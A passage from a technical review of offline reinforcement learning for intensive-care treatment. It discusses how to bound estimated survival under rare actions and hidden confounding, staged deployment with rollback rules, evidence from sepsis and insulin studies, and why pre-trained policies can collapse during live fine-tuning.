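None of the three well-known medical RL papers that Rhee reviewed, including the one on the AI Clinician, reported FQE. The fourth step is the most useful addition, since it takes little effort and revealed the false gain in this study. The 10% rule should also set a minimum number of patients, because 10% of a 500-patient test set is only 50 people. Rhee derived the list from a single registry, and nobody has yet shown that policies that pass it do better in practice.

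### Reporting a range

When the records contain too few examples of a treatment, any single estimate depends on an assumption about what that treatment would have done. Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026), in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, measured how much this assumption matters in ICU-Sepsis, a simulator that other researchers built from intensive-care records. The simulator has 713 patient states and 25 actions, which make 17,825 combinations, but only 2,238 of these appeared often enough in the records for the builders to estimate what happens next.

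By default, the simulator assumes a rare action has the average effect of the common actions in the same state. Under this rule, random doses lead to 78.0% survival, almost the same as the clinicians' 78.2%. An alternative setting assumes every rare action kills the patient. Survival then falls to 0.8% for random doses and 41.6% for the clinicians, who took at least one rare action in nearly half of stays.

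Alif and colleagues propose reporting both the pessimistic and the default value. The pessimistic value is a lower bound whatever the rare actions do. The default value is an upper bound if rare actions are no better than common ones. Without that assumption, the upper bound is higher.

| Policy | Lower bound | Upper bound, no hidden benefit | Upper bound, no assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy using only common actions | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
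| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 70.5% | 80.2% | 83.8% |
| Implicit Q-learning | 78.0% | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 76.2% | 78.5% | 79.8% |
| Clinicians | 41.6% | 78.2% | 89.2% |
| Random doses | 0.8% | 78.0% | 99.7% |

Given the simulator's other estimates, one policy is certain to beat another only if its lower bound is above the other's upper bound. Among comparisons in which at least one policy took rare actions, 6.6% met this standard without the assumption and 46.3% with it. No policy was certain to beat the clinicians without the assumption. Half of the claims that needed the assumption failed if rare actions had as little as 9% of their largest possible hidden benefit.

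Alif and colleagues also tried the method on a simulated sepsis problem with known answers. None of 152,237 certified comparisons was wrong when the researchers used the true effects of common treatments. When they estimated those effects from data, about one in ten was wrong. The ranges account for uncertainty about rare treatments but not for sampling error or confounding in the estimated effects of common ones, so a hospital would need to widen them.

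### Releasing a policy only if its lower bound is good enough

*High-confidence off-policy evaluation* calculates a lower bound on a policy's performance, which developers can use to decide whether to release it. *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, describes an algorithm for which the user chooses a minimum performance and an error rate $\delta$. The probability that the algorithm returns a policy that performs below the minimum is at most $\delta$. A hospital would naturally set the minimum at the survival rate its doctors already achieve. If that rate is 80%, a policy with an estimated survival rate of 83% but a lower bound of 79% would be rejected.

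A simple way to calculate the margin is Hoeffding's inequality. If each patient's contribution to the estimate lies within a range of width $b$, the error is at most

$$b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. With 20,000 patients, 90% agreement at each of 18 decisions and a reward of 100 for survival, a matching patient contributes up to about 670 points, and the 95% margin is 6.4 points. At 50% agreement it is about 250,000 points, on a scale that ends at 100.

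Because strict margins are so wide, researchers often use approximations. A normal approximation gives a margin of about three points in the 90% agreement case. In simulated tests, *Hyperparameter Optimization Can Even be Harmful in Off-Policy Learning* (2024) found that a bound based on the t-test was tighter than Hoeffding's and failed about as often as $\delta$ allowed. But there is no good reason to trust a normal approximation when the effective sample size is two.

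Another option is the bootstrap, which needs less data than exact bounds. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) combined it with learned models of the environment. The developer draws thousands of random samples from the test patients, repeats the estimate for each, and takes a value that 95% of the results exceed. The method can fail badly when harms are rare. If a dose kills one patient in 1,000 and none of the test patients who received it died, no sample will include a death from that dose.

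Abdelwahed, Hanna and Taylor (2024), in *Conservative Evaluation of Offline Policy Learning*, used bootstrap lower bounds on a policy's performance to decide when it was ready for release. They trained the policy, computed the bound on separate records, and kept training if the bound was too low. They tested this method in a simple simulated driving task, where they could check whether the new policy was better than the old one. Bounds from a learned model or a weighted doubly robust estimator correctly showed that the new policy had become better, but bounds from weighted importance sampling never did.

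On sepsis records, whether the policy could be released depended on the choice of estimator. The doubly robust lower bound rose above the clinicians' results, which would have allowed release, but the bound from weighted importance sampling did not, and the learned model's estimates showed no progress. Abdelwahed and colleagues couldn't tell which was right because they had no true answer to compare against. They also had too few patients to use new ones for each of ten checks, which gave the policy several chances to pass by luck. A hospital should choose its estimator before it sees the results and keep some patients for a single final test.

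If new records keep arriving, the hospital can instead use bounds that remain valid no matter how often it checks the results. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) provides such bounds for one-off decisions and applies them to the difference in results between the new policy and the current one. The developer releases the new policy once the lower bound on the difference is above zero, and discards it once the upper bound is below zero.

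### Why the guarantee fails under hidden confounding

All of these bounds measure uncertainty due to limited data, and they assume that the records include every shared cause of treatment and outcome. In the earlier example, the hospital did not record severity, and a program learned to withhold a useful drug. With 20,000 records, the program's estimated survival rate is 82%, with a margin of error of less than one point, while the doctors' is 74.2%. The program's policy passes easily, although it would cause more deaths than the doctors' choices.

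*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* suggests that a new policy is safe to deploy if the interval for its estimated value is narrow and lies above the current policy's value. This holds only without hidden confounding. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) considers such confounding likely in sepsis records because doctors probably used information missing from the database. FQE and doubly robust estimators don't solve this because, as Namkoong and colleagues explain, neither the outcome model nor the weights can correct for an unrecorded factor.

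Errors from unrecorded variables compound over repeated decisions. If one such variable shifts the doctors' probability of choosing an action by up to 10% at each decision, the weight given to a patient's record in the estimate can be wrong by a factor of 5.6 after 18 decisions. At 20%, the factor is about 27. Worst-case bounds that allow for this at every decision are usually too wide to be useful.

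Estimates of a policy's results from recorded data can be informative if hidden factors affect only one decision. Namkoong and colleagues give the example of deciding whether to give antibiotics to a patient who has just arrived with sepsis. The doctor may notice signs of heart failure that are not yet in the records, but the team then follows standard procedures based on recorded measurements. Their method calculates how strong the hidden influence on that first decision would have to be to reverse the ranking of two policies. If doctors consider an influence of that strength plausible, the hospital needs a trial that randomises the first decision.

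## Moving from records to live use in stages

A good score on recorded data justifies testing a policy further, but not letting it treat patients. Developers can increase its influence in steps: test it on other hospitals' records, run it alongside doctors without showing them its recommendations, let it give advice that doctors may refuse, and then compare patients treated with and without it in a controlled trial. After that, they monitor it in routine use. Faults found in the early steps will have affected few patients or none.

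### The evidence ladder

Zhao arranges the evidence for a medical RL system as a ladder with six rungs. The higher rungs depend on the lower ones and can't replace them.

| Rung | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Whether the states, actions and reward make clinical sense | Whether the records can answer the question |
| Identification | Whether the records contain enough comparable patients | That the records omit nothing important |
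| Estimation | How the policy would perform if the assumptions hold | Whether they do hold, or how staff would use the advice |
| Stress testing | Which plausible changes would make the policy fail | Failures that nobody thought to test |
| Prospective study | How the policy works with real staff and, in a randomised trial, whether patients do better | Very rare harms, or results in very different hospitals |
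| Lifecycle monitoring | Whether results change after release | Why they changed, unless some patients still go without the system |

The first four stages need only records and expert judgement. The fifth covers most of the move into live use, from external validation to a trial. Zhao also wants every study to state the highest stage it has reached, so that nobody mistakes a simulated result for a clinical one.

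### External validation and silent running

External validation means testing a system on data from places that did not supply its training data. It can reveal weaknesses in systems that hospitals already use. The Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used program that warns of sepsis, detected only 33% of cases in an independent test, and only 12% of its alarms were correct, according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*.

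That program only makes predictions, so testers could compare its alarms with what happened. Testing a treatment policy on records from other hospitals can reveal that it depends on one hospital's habits, but the result is still an off-policy estimate, based on what happened to patients when clinicians chose the treatments.

In silent running, also called shadow mode, the system receives live data and makes recommendations that the treating staff don't see. This can reveal look-ahead bias that doesn't show in finished records, for example when a blood test is timestamped noon but the result arrived at two o'clock.

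Doctors who are not treating the patients can also review the silent recommendations for dangerous doses. In a related check, the "Clinician Turing Test", clinicians try to tell a system's treatment recommendations from real clinicians' decisions. *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* proposes this test for a program that advises on ventilated patients. The test could catch bizarre advice, but a system might pass just by repeating doctors' usual mistakes.

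Because nobody follows the advice during silent running, this stage can't show whether the advice helps or how the policy would perform under the distribution shift its own doses would cause.

### The AI Clinician since 2018

Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* reported that the AI Clinician analysed the records of 96,000 patients and matched or beat the doctors' decisions 98% of the time. The patients never received the AI's alternative doses, so "beat" could only mean that those doses had a higher estimated value.

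*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports that the researchers trained the policy on data from 17,083 patients and used the other patients' data for testing. One of the system's senior developers said that it had learned from nearly 100,000 cases, which he compared to the lifetime experience of eight doctors (NIHR Imperial BRC, 2018), but that figure includes the patients used for testing. The training patients were treated in intensive-care units in Boston between 2001 and 2012, so the policy learned from care that is now at least 14 years old.

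The evaluation relied on weighted importance sampling and, as Rhee noted, did not report FQE. This weakens the evidence that the policy is better than doctors, though it doesn't prove that the policy is bad.

Imperial's researchers went on to stress-test the system. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defined four clinical hazards in sepsis treatment and examined the policy against them. Their XP1 study received ethical approval in January 2022. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a plan to run the system in shadow mode in two groups of NHS hospitals and later show its recommendations to clinicians. The study was small, with 15 expected participants (FindATrial's *AI tool for personalized sepsis treatment recommendations*).

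The next study, XP2, would put the system on bedside computers in four intensive-care units, with a target of 64 participants. According to MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2*, doctors would say whether each dose looked too high or too low, whether they would change their prescription, and whether they would step in if a machine were about to give the dose. The study would also record crashes, delays and missing data. It was meant to prepare for a large randomised trial, not to measure survival.

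XP2 was due to finish in June 2023. Its registry entry, dated February 2023, now lists its status as "unknown" (AI Analytics' *AI Clinician XP2*). No results from XP1 or XP2 appear to have been published, and no randomised trial has followed. In October 2018, Imperial described a trial in UK hospitals as the next step.

### A learned rule for starting vasopressin

The OVISS study addressed a much narrower question than the AI Clinician. Doctors usually treat septic shock, in which sepsis causes dangerously low blood pressure, with norepinephrine first. They may then add vasopressin, but there is little trial evidence on when to start it. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, trained a policy that decides every hour whether to start it.

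Researchers developed a policy for starting vasopressin from the records of 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals. They then tested it on records of another 628 patients from those hospitals and 10,217 from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States. In the outside hospitals, the policy would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, while doctors started it in 31%. The policy would also have started vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose was lower, at a median of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37.

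Agreement with the policy was associated with lower odds of death in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). Murray and colleagues describe this as a projected reduction in deaths if the policy had guided treatment. That goes too far, because the analysis compared hours in which doctors did and did not act as the policy recommended, rather than patients treated according to the policy throughout with patients who received ordinary care. Even among patients who received vasopressin and for whom the policy recommended it, the starting hours matched in only 14% of cases.

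The result also depended on analysis choices that have no obvious right answer. When Kalimouttou and colleagues lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95, the odds ratio moved to 0.91 and its confidence interval included 1, which means no effect. The association also lost statistical significance with two-hour steps and with different reward weights. The E-value was only 1.46, so a fairly modest unrecorded factor could explain the whole association. The records didn't include the source of the infection or when doctors brought it under control, and either could have an effect that large.

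The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review by critical-care doctors, raises two further problems. The training method did not penalize actions that doctors had never taken in a given situation, so it lacked the pessimism of most recent methods. The reward gave one point for each hour survived and subtracted 20 for death, so, other things being equal, a patient who left intensive care alive after 24 hours scored the same as one who died after 44.

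The researchers planned to use the policy in real clinical settings (HospiMedica's *AI helps optimize therapy selection and dosing for septic shock*), but no trial of it appears to have begun. In October 2026, researchers at Intermountain Health in Utah announced that a simpler version of the idea, giving vasopressin earlier, did not improve survival in a trial (Infosalus' *Sepsis* (2026)). The trial covered 3,959 patients at 13 US hospitals, according to Quotidiano Sanità's *Shock settico. Anticipare la vasopressina non migliora sopravvivenza e recupero* (2026).

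This appears to be the VASSPR trial, also sponsored by Intermountain. According to *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock*, the trial randomly assigned whole hospitals to start vasopressin once norepinephrine reached either 0.1 or 0.4 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and hospitals switched between the two thresholds.

The trial doesn't refute the OVISS policy, which also uses organ failure, blood lactate and time since the start of shock. A policy that selects the right patients could still help even if a single threshold for everyone does not. But the OVISS policy would give vasopressin to nearly nine in ten patients, so much of its predicted benefit presumably came from using the drug more and earlier, and the trial makes that benefit less likely.

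### From insulin records to patients

RL-DITR, a system that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, has moved further through the stages toward live use. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) used the records of 12,981 patients to build a model of how blood sugar responds to treatment. They trained the dosing policy on this model while also training it to imitate doctors, which kept its doses within a reasonable range.

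The researchers then tested it in four stages:

1. They compared it with 15 doctors on 40 past patients. Its doses differed from an expert panel's by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors and 0.95 for senior ones.
2. At a different hospital, experts reviewed plans for 45 patients without knowing who had written them. They preferred the system's plan to the treating doctor's in about 64% of comparisons.
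3. They installed it in a hospital's computer system, where specialists judged its advice for 20 current patients.
4. They used it to treat 16 patients for five days, with doctors approving each dose.

In the last stage, average blood sugar fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre, and nobody had severe low blood sugar. But the patients had come to hospital to get their blood sugar under control, so it would probably have fallen under ordinary care too. The study shows that the system can work on a ward, but it had no control group, so it doesn't show that the system does better than doctors.

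*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a later randomised trial from the same hospital group, which assigned 149 patients at three Chinese hospitals to doses from an AI system or from senior specialists. Patients in the AI group spent 76.4% of the time within the target range, compared with 73.6% in the other group. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −2.7 to 8.0 points. The system met the standard the researchers had set in advance for "not inferior", which was a shortfall of less than six points.

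This is the best evidence so far that such a system can match specialists for five days, but the trial may not have tested RL-DITR. Ying and colleagues cite a different earlier study as the source of their system and do not describe the system as RL. Another trial, with 140 patients in general wards, was listed as recruiting in August 2025 (DecenTrialz's *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Insulin System in Type 2 Diabetes in General Wards*).

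### How few trials there are

Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, searched for randomised trials up to November 2025. They found ten, only five of which tested AI. In eight of the ten, the system improved some part of the care process, such as how early staff noticed that a patient was getting worse. In two, the system reduced deaths, and both of these systems warn of danger rather than choose treatments.

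Better care processes don't guarantee better survival. In a randomised trial reported by Clinical Trials Arena, AI feedback raised doctors' compliance with a US sepsis protocol from 70.1% to 82.9% but had no significant effect on deaths within 30 days.

As of December 2026, no randomised trial of a sepsis treatment policy learned by offline RL appears to have reported results. The vasopressin trial reported in 2026 tested fixed thresholds. So although many offline RL policies for intensive care have good estimated results, no trial has shown that any of them saves lives.

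### What a doctor's approval changes

Letting doctors refuse advice seems to make a system safer, but it also changes what researchers are testing. Suppose the system recommends the action $\hat a(s)$ in state $s$ and the doctor accepts with probability $\alpha(s)$. Otherwise, the doctor chooses according to $\pi_c$. The patient is then treated under the joint policy

$$\pi_{\text{joint}}(a\mid s) = \alpha(s)\,\mathbb{1}\{a=\hat a(s)\} + \big(1-\alpha(s)\big)\,\pi_c(a\mid s).$$

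Off-policy evaluation usually assumes that doctors always accept the system's recommendation, so that $\alpha(s)=1$. In practice, acceptance varies with the patient and the doctor, and some doctors choose a dose between the recommended one and their own.

Suppose the advice differs from the doctor's plan for 200 patients. Following the advice lowers the risk of death by 10 percentage points for 150 of them and raises it by 20 points for the other 50.

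| How doctors respond | Deaths prevented | Deaths caused | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept all the advice | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Accept 60% of the good advice and 20% of the bad | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| Accept 20% of the good advice and 40% of the bad | 3 | 4 | −1 |

The same software can therefore save lives in one hospital and cause deaths in another. A trial measures how the doctors and the system perform together, so its result may not hold if less experienced staff use the system, if the screen presents the advice differently, or if the hospital later lets the software give doses by itself.

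Doctors have particular trouble judging a system that is supposed to outperform them. The system can't improve care if they accept only advice that matches what they would have done anyway, but they can't catch its mistakes if they accept everything. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* calls this a "mysterious oracle dilemma", because the advice may be better on average but occasionally harmful, and may come without an explanation.

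Researchers can safely study over-trust by giving doctors bad advice in a simulation. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, doctors examined six simulated sepsis patients, with a mannequin in the bed and a researcher playing the nurse. The doctors prescribed fluid and vasopressor after receiving safe or unsafe AI advice. In a pilot, other doctors agreed with 93% of the researchers' safe and unsafe labels. Such labels work only for advice that is plainly wrong, since experts often disagree about the best dose.

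Doctors accepted 90.2% of RL-DITR's recommendations in its small trial and 752 of 760 in the trial by Ying and colleagues. These high rates could mean that the advice was excellent, that it was close to what the doctors already planned, or that the doctors had stopped checking it carefully. The larger trial had only eight refusals, so it provides little evidence about whether doctors would notice a dangerous dose.

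Doctors can also ignore good advice. Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, warn that frequent false alarms reduce trust and make staff slower to respond. A hospital should therefore record what the doctor planned before seeing the advice, what the system recommended, what the patient received, and, if the treatment differed from the recommendation, why the doctor refused the advice.

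### How much live evidence rare harms require

If a system seriously harms a fraction $p$ of patients, the chance of seeing no such harm in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Cases with no serious harm | Highest rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 16 (the RL-DITR trial) | 1 in 6 |
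| 75 (the AI group in the later insulin trial) | 1 in 25 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Even after 3,000 cases without a serious harm, a hospital network that treats 10,000 sepsis patients a year could still expect up to ten such harms annually. If one harm occurs among the 3,000, the upper limit on the harm rate rises to about 1 in 630. The test is also hard for a fairly safe system to pass. A system with a true harm rate of 1 in 2,000 would get through 3,000 cases without a harm only 22% of the time.

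The cases have to be independent. Three thousand dosing decisions for 167 patients don't count as 3,000 cases, because decisions for the same patient are closely linked. Patients at the same hospital also share staff, equipment and software faults. If 20 hospitals contribute 150 patients each and the correlation between patients within a hospital is 0.02, the 3,000 patients provide about as much information as 750 independent ones, so the limit is about 1 in 250.

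Silent cases don't count towards this total either. Finding no dangerous recommendations in 3,000 silent cases puts an upper limit on how often the system gives advice that reviewers would recognise as dangerous, but not on how often patients come to harm when doctors follow its advice.

Counting harms works when the treatment clearly caused them, as with an insulin overdose. But many sepsis patients die whatever the dose, so researchers need a comparison group to detect extra deaths. A trial that randomises individual patients needs about 12,000 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 20% to 18%.

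### When to advance, stop or roll back

Zhao recommends monitoring the actions a system chooses, patients' outcomes overall and in subgroups, doctors' overrides and the quality of the data. Important changes should lead to a review, a new prospective test, or a rollback, which means withdrawing the current version. Zhao leaves the thresholds to each project. For a sepsis policy in 20 hospitals with 500 patients each a year, they might look like this:

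| Stage | Evidence needed to enter it | Reasons to stop or step back |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | At outside hospitals, the lower bound on survival is at most three points below the doctors' result | Advice that arrives too late, or any dose on the blocked list |
| Bedside advice | Reviewers find no dangerous recommendation in 3,000 silent cases, and doctors reject at least nine in ten unsafe suggestions in simulations | A serious harm that reviewers attribute to the advice |
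| Randomised trial | No such harm in the first 200 patients after 90 days | An independent board finds that deaths have risen, or that a benefit has become very unlikely |
| Routine use | The trial shows fewer deaths, or a clear benefit of another kind with no meaningful rise in deaths | More deaths than expected, a change in patients or records, or a sharp change in overrides |

Without the pause after 200 patients, the 20 hospitals would treat nearly 2,500 before the first 90-day result came in.

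A single event can justify an immediate stop, such as a dose that any specialist would call dangerous. Death rates vary by chance, so deciding when a rise justifies stopping requires a statistical rule. If a hospital ran an ordinary test at the 5% level on each week's results, it would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, and staff would soon ignore the alarms. The hospital should instead use limits designed for repeated checks. Introducing the system at different hospitals at different times, in random order, also helps, because the hospitals still waiting show whether deaths are rising everywhere.

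A sharp rise or fall in how often doctors override the software's advice can signal trouble. If they suddenly override twice as much of it, the patients or the software may have changed. If overrides fall almost to zero, doctors may have stopped checking the advice.

The right rollback depends on the fault. If a new version gives worse advice, the hospital can restore the old one. If a laboratory has changed its units, the old version will receive the same wrong numbers, so doctors should take over completely. In either case, switching off the software must not stop a patient's infusion, because suddenly stopping a vasopressor can be fatal. The current dose should continue until a doctor reviews it.

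Any doctor should be able to stop using the system for one patient, and the hospital should name someone on every shift who can stop it for all of them. Staff should rehearse stopping it before the first patient receives advice. An updated version should run silently again before anyone acts on its advice, even if an FDA change plan allows its release without a new submission.

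## Why a pre-trained policy can get worse when it starts learning live

A policy that has passed every offline test can still get much worse within a few thousand updates once it starts learning from its own live actions. Researchers call this continued training offline-to-online fine-tuning. They have measured the decline mostly in simulators, where failures are harmless.

### How far performance falls

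Wang and colleagues, who gave the example of the learning controller for hospital heating, measure the damage as

$$\frac{\min(p_1,p_2,\dots)-p_0}{p_0},$$

where $p_0$ is the starting policy's score and $p_1, p_2, \dots$ are its scores during fine-tuning. A policy that starts at 90 and falls to 20 has a degradation of −78%, even if it later climbs to 95. That is the right way to count for safety, because the later recovery does nothing for a patient treated at the low point.

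Researchers trained near-optimal policies on expert records of simulated robots and then fine-tuned them with four methods, three of which included some protection against a drop in performance. With every method, the policies got worse in at least one of the two tasks. In another experiment, the researchers started from policies of different quality and continued training with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard online algorithm. In two of three tasks, all the policies fell to nearly the level of random actions before they recovered. In the third, the better policies fell further than the worse ones.

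A policy that gets worse takes time to recover. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 24 runs with simulated running and hopping robots. The median run needed 12,000 steps to return to its starting level, and the slowest needed 38,000. At 18 decisions per patient, 12,000 steps would be about 670 patients, or 16 months of admissions at a hospital that treats 500 sepsis patients a year. Robots are a poor guide to how fast a sepsis program would recover, but the program would also have to wait 90 days for each result. The same paper suggests keeping the offline policy as a fallback, or delaying aggressive updates.

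### How one wrong estimate spreads

Pessimistic training lowers value estimates only in situations that appear in the records, and estimates for other situations can be arbitrary. Wang and colleagues illustrate the danger with a single overvalued state, an example that is easy to adapt to a hospital setting.

Suppose treatment A saves 80% of a certain kind of patient, and the program has estimated this correctly. Treatment B leads to a condition that nobody in the records reached, from which only 20% recover. The program never trained on that condition, so the value it assigns, 100, comes only from its initial parameters. Its estimate for B happens to be 79. As long as the policy is frozen, it always chooses A, and the error is harmless.

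When the program starts exploring, it gives B to one patient. This example assumes that each update moves an estimate a tenth of the way towards its target, that there is no discounting, and that results match their averages. The estimate for B rises from 79 to 81.1, because B led to a condition with an estimated value of 100. B now looks better than A, so the program gives B to the next patient even without exploring. Each poor result lowers the estimate for the new condition, but the estimate for B falls more slowly. Six patients receive B before its estimate drops below 80 and the program returns to A. About one of the six survives, whereas A would have saved nearly five.

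A neural network can make this worse, because an update based on one patient also changes the estimates for others. Wang and colleagues checked SAC for this problem after 10,000 updates and found that its policy had shifted towards actions that the offline Q-function rated highly but the offline policy had avoided because the records had few or no examples of them.

Overvalued states may not fully explain the collapse. In *ANCHOR*, Cho, Im and colleagues (2026) tried to stop it by penalising changes to the Q-values. The penalty slowed the changes, but the policies still collapsed. The researchers conclude that developers also need to restrain the policy directly.

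### Stability against speed

One remedy is to keep using a cautious offline algorithm after release. Wang and colleagues tested three such algorithms, which all largely avoided the drop in performance, though implicit Q-learning was less reliable than the other two. But they learned more slowly, and SAC improved much more in some tasks.

Stronger pessimism can backfire. When Wang and colleagues trained ten Q-functions and used the lowest estimate, performance in two of three tasks dropped quickly and had not recovered after 700,000 steps. Their measurements suggest that the estimates had become far too low. If a program estimates that its usual treatment saves 40% of patients when it actually saves 80%, an untried treatment that saves 60% will look like a big improvement until the program corrects its estimate for the usual one.

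Cho and colleagues propose a compromise in which the program starts close to the offline policy and gradually gains freedom. They subtract a penalty for departing from the offline policy $\pi_{\text{off}}$, with a weight $\beta$ that shrinks to zero. In theory, the best policy under this penalty chooses actions in proportion to

$$\pi_{\text{off}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\{Q(s,a)/\beta\}.$$

Suppose the offline policy gives treatment A to 90% of similar patients and B to 10%, and new data put B's Q-value ten points above A's. The program would raise B's share to 15% at $\beta = 20$, 23% at $\beta = 10$, and 94% at $\beta = 2$. If the ten-point advantage is an error, a high $\beta$ leaves time to detect it while few patients are receiving B.

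In six simulated robot tasks, the method greatly reduced early collapses and had the best average final success rate. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a similar gradual change from the offline training objective to the online one. If the starting policy is poor, such methods prolong its poor decisions by keeping the system close to it.

### Automatic Jump-Start

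Another way to limit the damage is to control when the learning policy may act. In Jump-Start, a trusted guide policy makes the first decisions in each episode and the learning policy makes the rest. With 18 decisions per patient, the learning policy might at first make only the last one, then the last two, and so on. A late mistake leaves less time for further problems than an early one, which can lead to a long series of unfamiliar situations.

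Deciding when to give the learner more control is difficult. The original method compares recent results with the best earlier ones, allowing some tolerance. Wang and colleagues found that a small tolerance worked best with a near-optimal guide and a larger one with a mediocre guide. A developer would have to try several tolerances in live use to find the right one, and offline training is supposed to avoid such trial and error. Fixed schedules did no better, and every one that Wang and colleagues tried led to severe drops in performance.

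Their version, Automatic Jump-Start, replaces the tolerance with an estimate:

1. Before release, fitted Q-evaluation estimates the offline policy's value from the records.
2. The guide controls the whole episode at first.
3. After each episode, fitted Q-evaluation estimates the value of the current combination of guide and learner, using the old records and the new data.
4. If this estimate is at least as high as the original one, the learner takes over a few steps earlier in the next episode. Otherwise the division stays as it is.

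The guide also keeps learning, using a cautious offline algorithm, while the learner uses SAC. Wang and colleagues tested this on three simulated robots with recorded data of three quality levels, running each of the nine combinations 15 times with default settings. The average drop in performance was only slightly larger than with the cautious algorithm alone, and the final improvement was similar to SAC's. The learner controlled fewer than 100 of the 1,000 steps in an episode when the guide was near-optimal, but took over much faster when the guide was mediocre.

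These are good results for robots, but two of the method's assumptions are doubtful in a hospital. An overdose of vasopressor can kill a patient in the 68th hour as easily as in the first, so a late decision is not necessarily a safe one. The method also relies on fitted Q-evaluation, which gave false reassurance in both the simulated diabetes study and the Korean stroke study, and overestimating the learner's performance would give the learner more control.

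### When there is also a cost limit

Fine-tuning is harder if the policy must also keep some measured harm below a limit. In *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024) trace the difficulty to two things the policy inherits from offline training.

One reason a pre-trained policy can get worse is that its cost estimates (Q-values) are distorted. Methods such as CPQ deliberately raise the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions, while most recorded actions caused no harm and so have an estimated cost close to zero. After release, the policy hardly explores, even when its cost is far below the limit, because every unfamiliar action looks dangerous compared with the familiar ones.

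The other is the Lagrange multiplier, which sets the penalty per unit of harm. In a task where a simulated ball must circle inside a safe area, one offline method ended with a multiplier of about 1,500, while online training needed about 0.65. The best policies in this task score around 600 points, so at 1,500 a single unit of harm would outweigh the whole score. Starting the multiplier at zero causes the opposite problem, because the policy can break the harm limit with little penalty until the multiplier rises.

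Their method, Marvel, has a remedy for each. Before release, *value pre-alignment* re-evaluates the offline policy on the records without the artificial penalties, but leaves the policy unchanged. It works like fitted Q-evaluation with a small bonus for actions about which the policy is undecided. Chen and colleagues measured the correlation between the Q-values' ranking of actions and the ranking by actual results, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. In the circling task, the correlation for recorded situations rose from −0.39, which is worse than chance, to 0.83.

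During fine-tuning, Marvel sets the multiplier with a controller of the kind that engineers use in thermostats and cruise control:

$$\lambda = \max(0,\; K_p\,e + I + K_d\,D).$$

Here $e$ is how far recent costs are above the limit, $I$ is the excess that has built up over time, and $D$ is how fast costs are rising. $K_p$ and $K_d$ set how strongly the controller reacts. Marvel makes the controller react more strongly when costs are over the limit and less strongly when they are under it, which prevents the multiplier from swinging back and forth.

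Chen and colleagues tested Marvel on ten simulated tasks with a cost limit of 20. The table shows reward and cost, in that order, for three of the tasks after 500 updates.

| Task | Offline policy | Ordinary fine-tuning | Training from scratch | Marvel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circling | 166 / 11.0 | 177 / 18.5 | 242 / 10.9 | 604 / 19.8 |
| Car, running | 544 / 72.0 | 391 / 16.9 | 294 / 7.2 | 548 / 18.2 |
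| Ball, running | 262 / 3.0 | 132 / 23.0 | 315 / 5.6 | 307 / 5.5 |

In two of these tasks, ordinary fine-tuning did worse than training from scratch. Chen and colleagues gave ordinary fine-tuning the same controller as Marvel, so the gap between the two comes from the pre-alignment. With pre-alignment but an ordinary multiplier, costs took much longer to fall.

The final figures don't show the spikes in cost that can occur when fine-tuning begins, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge. When they used a different offline method for the running car, Marvel's cost after 100 updates was 60, three times the limit, though it later fell to 19.2. Each update used three episodes, so in a clinic where each episode was one patient, about 300 patients would be treated before harm came under control. The researchers also found that pre-alignment tended to overvalue unfamiliar actions, which they consider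 useful because it encourages exploration. That is true for a robot in a simulator, but in a dosing program it would recreate the fault that pessimistic training was meant to remove.

### What to preserve: the policy, the data or neither

Developers have to decide what to carry over from offline training. They can hold the program close to the offline policy, keep training it on the old records alongside the new data, do both, or do neither. Published results seem to conflict, with the same choice helping in one task and hurting in another.

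In *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Ni and colleagues (2025) suggest that live learning should preserve whichever is better, the pre-trained policy or the behaviour in the records. A policy can be worse than the behaviour it was trained on, for example when the records come from near-experts and the only reward is for completing the whole task. They tested the idea in 63 cases, using three pre-training methods on each of 21 combinations of task and dataset.

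| Starting position | What to preserve | Cases that fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Policy clearly better than the records | The policy | 24 of 32 |
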